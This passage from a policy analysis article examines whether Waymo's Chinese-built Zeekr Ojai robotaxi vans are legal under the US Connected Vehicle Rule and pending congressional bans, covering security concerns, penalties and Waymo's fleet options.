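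The rule leaves out cameras, lidar and radar, which the Commerce Department considers low-risk. It also leaves out open-source software and firmware, the basic code built into a component.

### Why Waymo says the Ojai complies

Waymo's argument, as Axios reports it, is that Zeekr supplies only the basic vehicle. Applied to the rule, the argument has four steps:

1. Zeekr builds the van without communications equipment, so it is not yet a connected vehicle when it reaches the United States.
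2. The van arrives without self-driving or communications software, so importing it doesn't break the software ban.
3. Waymo adds both in Mesa. The van becomes a connected vehicle there, using technology from an American company.
4. Waymo runs the taxi service, so no company under Chinese control sells a connected vehicle or offers rides in one.

The first three steps comply with the rule if the vans arrive as Waymo describes. The software ban depends on who developed and supplied the software, not on where the body was welded.

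The fourth step is more open to challenge, because Zeekr is under Chinese control and sells the vans to Waymo. The sale is legal only if a van without a radio is not a connected vehicle. If the Commerce Department decided that Zeekr was the manufacturer of the finished robotaxi, the sale could break the rule even if Waymo had written all the self-driving software. The department does not appear to have published a ruling on the Ojai. Companies can ask for an advisory opinion, but Waymo has not said whether it has one.

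Timing may also have helped Waymo, because the bans begin with model year 2027 and didn't apply to vans from earlier model years. Carmakers often start a model year in the previous summer or fall, so the vans now leaving Ningbo may be the first that have to pass the test.

The department can also authorize sales that the rule would otherwise block. Peters and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the department had not yet granted any individual exemptions. More recently, InsideEVs reported that the government had let Volvo keep selling cars but turned down Polestar. Both brands belong to the Geely group, as does Zeekr, so Chinese ownership alone doesn't determine the outcome.

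### The dispute over a "backdoor"

At a Senate hearing on self-driving cars on 4 February 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, attacked Waymo's arrangement as a "backdoor". Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, answered that the base vehicle comes without connectivity and that Waymo installs its own driving system in the United States.

"Backdoor" can mean a hidden way into a computer or a legal way around a ban. Peña's answer mainly concerns hidden access, so it does little to satisfy someone who wants no Chinese-built vehicles on American roads, whatever equipment they carry.

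#### Spying and sabotage

On security, the White House's *Protecting America from Connected Vehicle Technology from Countries of Concern* (2024), published when the rule was still a proposal, warned that connected vehicles can capture information about places and critical infrastructure. It also warned that an attacker could disrupt the vehicles.

A robotaxi seems an especially serious case because it films city streets all day and has data on where its passengers live and work. In *Moreno, Slotkin Win Broad Support to Defend American Auto Industry* (2026), a release from Moreno's office, Javier Palomarez of the United States Hispanic Business Council says that Chinese companies are legally required to share data with the Communist Party. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says in the same release that China could use connected cars to watch Americans and map infrastructure,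 or disable the cars "at will".

Waymo has a strong answer to concerns about spying. A vehicle needs sensors, a computer and a radio to collect, store and send data, and Waymo supplies all three on the Ojai. Zeekr would have to hide a transmitter in the van, with power and an antenna, where workers in Mesa wouldn't notice it when they remove panels to install sensors. One discovery would probably end the whole program. Waymo also owns every van, so it can take some apart to check them, which a government can't easily do with privately owned cars.

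The sabotage argument is harder to answer. The brakes, steering, motor and battery all need their own software, and Zeekr and its suppliers almost certainly wrote much of it. The existing rule doesn't cover this code unless it directly runs communications or self-driving. A hostile programmer could write code that stays inactive until a certain date or until a signal arrives through Waymo's own connection. If thousands of identical vans then stopped in traffic at once, they could block streets in several cities.

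Waymo can test for this and controls which messages reach those parts, but code designed to stay inactive is hard to find by testing. The company doesn't appear to have published an outside security audit of the base vehicle. There is no public evidence that the Ojai contains such code, so the case for a ban rests on how much damage it could do and how hard it would be to rule out.

#### Protecting American carmakers

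Many supporters of a ban are at least as concerned about jobs as about data collection. The bill that Moreno and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced in April opens with five findings. The first two are about the importance of the US car industry and the nearly eight million vehicles China exports each year, and data collection first appears in the third.

Moreno makes the economic argument, accusing the Chinese Communist Party of pumping "automotive fentanyl" into the United States and "decimating working-class jobs", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). General Motors, Honda, Nissan, Stellantis, the United Auto Workers and several steel groups praised the bill after a Senate committee approved it in July. Cleveland-Cliffs, a steelmaker, said the bill was critical to more than 25,000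 of its jobs.

They argue that China's subsidies let its carmakers sell a car for less than an unsubsidized company would spend to build it. John Bozzella, who heads the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, says American carmakers have to compete "with the entire country of China". Stumpf reports in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that Chinese brands had 14.6 percent of the European market in September. He also notes that if they were kept out of the United States, buyers would lose access to cheap, well-equipped cars and American manufacturers would face less pressure to improve.

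This argument applies only weakly to the Ojai. Waymo doesn't sell the van to the public, and even 5,000 of them would be about 0.03 percent of the roughly 16 million new vehicles Americans buy each year. But every Ojai is an order that could have gone to an American factory, and Waymo hopes to buy many thousands of vehicles. Supporters of the ban also want to stop Chinese manufacturers from gaining any foothold. Those objections would still apply even if a security audit showed that the van was perfectly safe.

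### What the Connected Vehicle Security Act would ban

The text that Moreno and Slotkin introduced on 29 April, the U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), covers technology from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. From 1 January 2027, it would ban the import, manufacture, sale or resale of a connected vehicle, or its "introduction into interstate commerce", if the vehicle meets any of these tests:

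- A company made it in one of the four countries.
- The government of one of those countries has jurisdiction over the company that makes or supplies it.
- Its designers worked in one of those countries.
- Owners based in those countries hold more than 15 percent of the manufacturer's shares, votes, board seats or other forms of control.

The Ojai meets at least three of the tests. Zeekr builds it in Ningbo, is subject to Chinese jurisdiction, and belongs to Geely. Waymo could dispute whether the Ojai meets the design test, since much of the design work took place in Gothenburg, but meeting one test is enough for a ban.

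#### Does it reach a van without a radio?

The April text seems written with Waymo's arrangement in mind. Its ban on Chinese-made vehicles applies whether or not they contain prohibited software or hardware, including when someone removes that equipment before import or plans to install it afterward.

The bill may have one gap, because it covers only "connected vehicles". Its definition includes any vehicle "designed, manufactured, or originally equipped" to communicate, even if the equipment is missing at the border. Waymo could argue that its van was built without a radio, rather than having one removed. But Zeekr designed the van to carry Waymo's equipment, and a robotaxi can't take bookings without a connection, so it would be difficult to argue that the van wasn't designed to communicate.

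Even if the base vehicle could be imported through this gap, the finished robotaxi would clearly be a connected vehicle. Its supplier would still be under Chinese jurisdiction, so the ban on manufacturing such vehicles or introducing them into commerce could apply in Mesa instead of at the port. Another clause extends the bans to products that a company renames or alters to get around them. Renaming the Zeekr RT the Ojai wouldn't by itself break the law, since the clause requires intent to evade the bans.

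The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 22 July with two amendments. According to the Automotive Service Association's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee Advances Connected Vehicle Security Act* (2026), one calls for a report on used cars whose airbags have deployed, and the other makes "technical and clarifying changes". Neither description suggests an exception for base vehicles. In their *Joint Statement on Senate Commerce Committee Passage*, the House sponsors, John Moolenaar and Debbie Dingell, thanked the senators for "rejecting weak amendments". Daniel Kishi of the think tank American Compass said the bill kept its "strongest protections intact".

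#### Penalties and permission

The minimum penalty under the April text is $1.5 million per violation or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For one van with a declared value of $38,000, the minimum would be $1.5 million, about 39 times that value. For a shipment of 350 vans, the fine would be at least $66.5 million if the government treated the shipment as one transaction, and at least $525 million if it treated each van separately. Each further day of a continuing violation counts as another violation.

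The Commerce Secretary could authorize a banned vehicle, but only with "clear and convincing evidence" that it poses no undue risk of data theft or remote control. The vehicle must also pose no risk to the "integrity of the industrial base". Waymo might be able to meet the first standard with technical evidence, but the second would be much harder to meet because it concerns the effect of Chinese manufacturing on American industry.

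The Secretary would have to notify Congress at least 60 days before any authorization took effect, and Congress could pass a resolution to block it. The bill also has an exception for testing by American companies, which could let Waymo import a few vans for its engineers but not for passenger service.

### What would happen to the vans already here?

Ojais already carrying passengers could probably stay on the road, because the April text's automatic bans cover importing, making and selling vehicles, but not driving them. But in July, Senator Bernie Moreno's office (2026) described the bill he had introduced as prohibiting the "import, sale, and operation" of Chinese-made vehicles, which goes further than those bans.

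The description may refer to another part of the bill, which requires the Commerce Secretary to prohibit specific transactions that pose an unacceptable threat. The bill defines "transaction" to include vehicle use, repairs and software updates. The Secretary could therefore order Waymo to stop running the vans, but would first have to find a threat and issue regulations. Until then, the existing service could continue.

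The legal position is less certain for vans that have landed but don't yet have the Waymo Driver. If imports have continued at their earlier pace, Waymo has about 3,700 of these, including some test vehicles. Installing the Driver in one after 1 January might count as manufacturing a connected vehicle, and sending it from Arizona to Nevada might count as introducing it into interstate commerce. Waymo could argue that the van entered American commerce when it cleared customs, before the ban began.

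That interpretation affects 3,700 vans, which come to about $320 million at $38,000 each plus the higher estimate of the tariff. Waymo could reduce its exposure by fitting out as many vans as possible before January, but at its recent pace of 100 to 150 a month it could finish only a small part of the stock.

### The version before the House in December

The text the House is due to consider differs from the April bill. EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) reports that the House text would stop "covered entities" from making, importing or selling "motor vehicles" primarily designed or manufactured in China or the other three countries, or by a "foreign entity of concern". The start date and penalties are the same as in the April bill. The bans would expire after 15 years unless the Commerce Secretary certified that national security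 still required them, and each extension could last five years.

The words "motor vehicles" could close the gap for vans without radios, since the Ojai is a motor vehicle whether or not it can communicate. But the effect also depends on whether Waymo, an American company, counts as a covered entity when it imports Chinese vehicles.

The meaning of "primarily" could also cause a dispute. If officials compared the value of the Chinese and American parts, a $38,000 van with $20,000 of Waymo equipment would be about two-thirds Chinese. The Chinese share would be less than a third if Waymo's additions were worth $85,000, as Morgan Stanley estimates. If officials instead looked at where workers assembled the body, battery and motor, the Ojai would be Chinese under either estimate.

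The ownership limit is now looser, at 20 percent through 2029 and 15 percent from 2030 (St-Pierre, 2026, *Un accord bipartisan permet à la Chambre de voter sur l'interdiction*). This could help Mercedes-Benz, whose Chinese shareholders own slightly less than 20 percent, but Zeekr's Chinese ownership far exceeds both limits. The Commerce Department could grant waivers to individual companies. Accounts of the agreement mention no exemption for Waymo, and the United Auto Workers said in July that it opposed special treatment for any multinational corporation.

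### A House bill with an exemption

The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would restrict Waymo less. The version that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved 48 to 1 in May would bar any manufacturer controlled by a foreign adversary from selling motor vehicles in the United States or importing them, directly or through another company. Taken alone, that ban would cover Zeekr's sales to Waymo.

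However, Peters and colleagues note an exemption for specific manufacturers whose transactions comply with the existing Connected Vehicle Rule. If Zeekr qualifies, Waymo could keep importing vans as long as its four-step argument holds. The main difference between the bills is that the Modernization Act would leave Waymo's current legal argument in place, while the Security Act would make most of it irrelevant.

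| Measure | What it restricts | Limit on Chinese ownership | Likely effect on new Ojais |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected Vehicle Rule, in force | Chinese-controlled technology and makers of connected vehicles | No fixed percentage | Legal if the base vehicle is not yet a connected vehicle |
| Security Act, April text | Connected vehicles made or designed in China | 15% | Almost certainly illegal without authorization |
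| Security Act, December House text | Vehicles primarily made or designed in China | 20%, then 15% from 2030 | Probably illegal without a waiver |
| Modernization Act, May text | Makers under a foreign adversary's control | Depends on control | Possibly legal through the exemption |

### Where the bills stand

Neither chamber had passed the Security Act by 4 December, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026). The bill's four main sponsors had just announced that House and Senate negotiators had reached an agreement, which Slotkin called a deal in principle. The House schedule lists the bill for possible consideration in the week of 7 December.

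House leaders plan to use an expedited procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, or 290 votes if all 435 members vote. Moreno expects the Senate to act soon afterward and says the bill has "massive support" there, according to Claims Journal's *Bill to Ban Chinese Cars Headed for Vote Next Week, Moreno Says* (2026). The agreement seems to have dealt with at least some earlier objections. *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reported that in July Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that the bill needed substantial revision before it could become law.

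The bill will expire if it hasn't become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would then have to introduce it again. President Trump would also have to sign it. In September he said he would accept Chinese companies building cars in the United States, which the bill would prevent in most cases. He gave no details, so his remark doesn't show that he would veto a ban.

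The full House doesn't appear to have voted on the Modernization Act since the committee approved it in May. Party leaders now back a separate ban, so the Act's milder approach looks less likely to determine what happens to the Ojai.

Section 353 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill is much narrower. It would keep certain foreign-linked connected vehicles off military property. After 1 July 2027, it would ban vehicles that the Connected Vehicle Rule already prohibits, and the Pentagon could add others from 2029. The first ban wouldn't cover the Ojai if it complies with the rule, but the Pentagon might add it later. At worst, Waymo would lose pickups inside bases, which could matter in a Navy city such as San Diego but wouldn't end imports. Congress dropped a similar measure from the previous year's defense bill, and it isn't clear whether this one will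 survive.

### Waymo's options if imports stop

Waymo hasn't publicly opposed the Security Act. A spokesperson told Axios that the company supports the "broader aims" of the bill's authors and intends to comply with the protections in the House and Senate bills. Waymo could comply by stopping its imports, so its pledge to comply doesn't mean it expects the Ojai to remain legal.

Waymo could draw on the vans already in the country if it could still put them into service. A stock of 3,700 would last about two years at 150 vans a month, a little over ten months at 350, and about three months at the nearly 1,200 that Waymo's 2027 goal requires. An import ban would therefore do little damage to Waymo's present rate of growth, but it would put the faster plan at risk. If Waymo put every landed van into service and retired no Jaguars, its fleet would have about 8,200 vehicles.

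Waymo should be able to keep repairing those vans. The April text bans Chinese communications hardware from 2030 but exempts repairs to vehicles from earlier model years. Body panels and sliding doors aren't communications hardware. Parts could still run short if Zeekr stopped making them for a van it could no longer sell in the United States.

Most of the other vehicles would have to come from Hyundai. The Ioniq 5 passes the test of where a vehicle is made because it is built in Georgia, and Hyundai is a South Korean company. Hyundai also belongs to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which has called for a ban on Chinese vehicles. Such a ban would make Waymo more dependent on Hyundai. But the Ioniq 5 is still in testing, and a delay would be much more expensive if Waymo couldn't order more Ojais in the meantime.

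Moving production of the Ojai to the United States would not be enough, because the ownership limit also applies to vehicles that Chinese-controlled companies build in American factories. Zeekr would still need a waiver. Another company could perhaps build the van under license, but Waymo has announced no such plan, and who supplies a vehicle also matters under the April text.

Axios suggests that Waymo might instead send future Ojais to robotaxi markets overseas, where the American ban wouldn't apply. This would preserve some of the work that Waymo and Zeekr have put into the van since 2021. It would take time, because Waymo needs permission to operate in each country, and its planned service in Munich isn't due to start until late 2027. It also wouldn't provide the vans that Waymo needs in Denver or Las Vegas, where nearly all of its service now depends on the Ojai.
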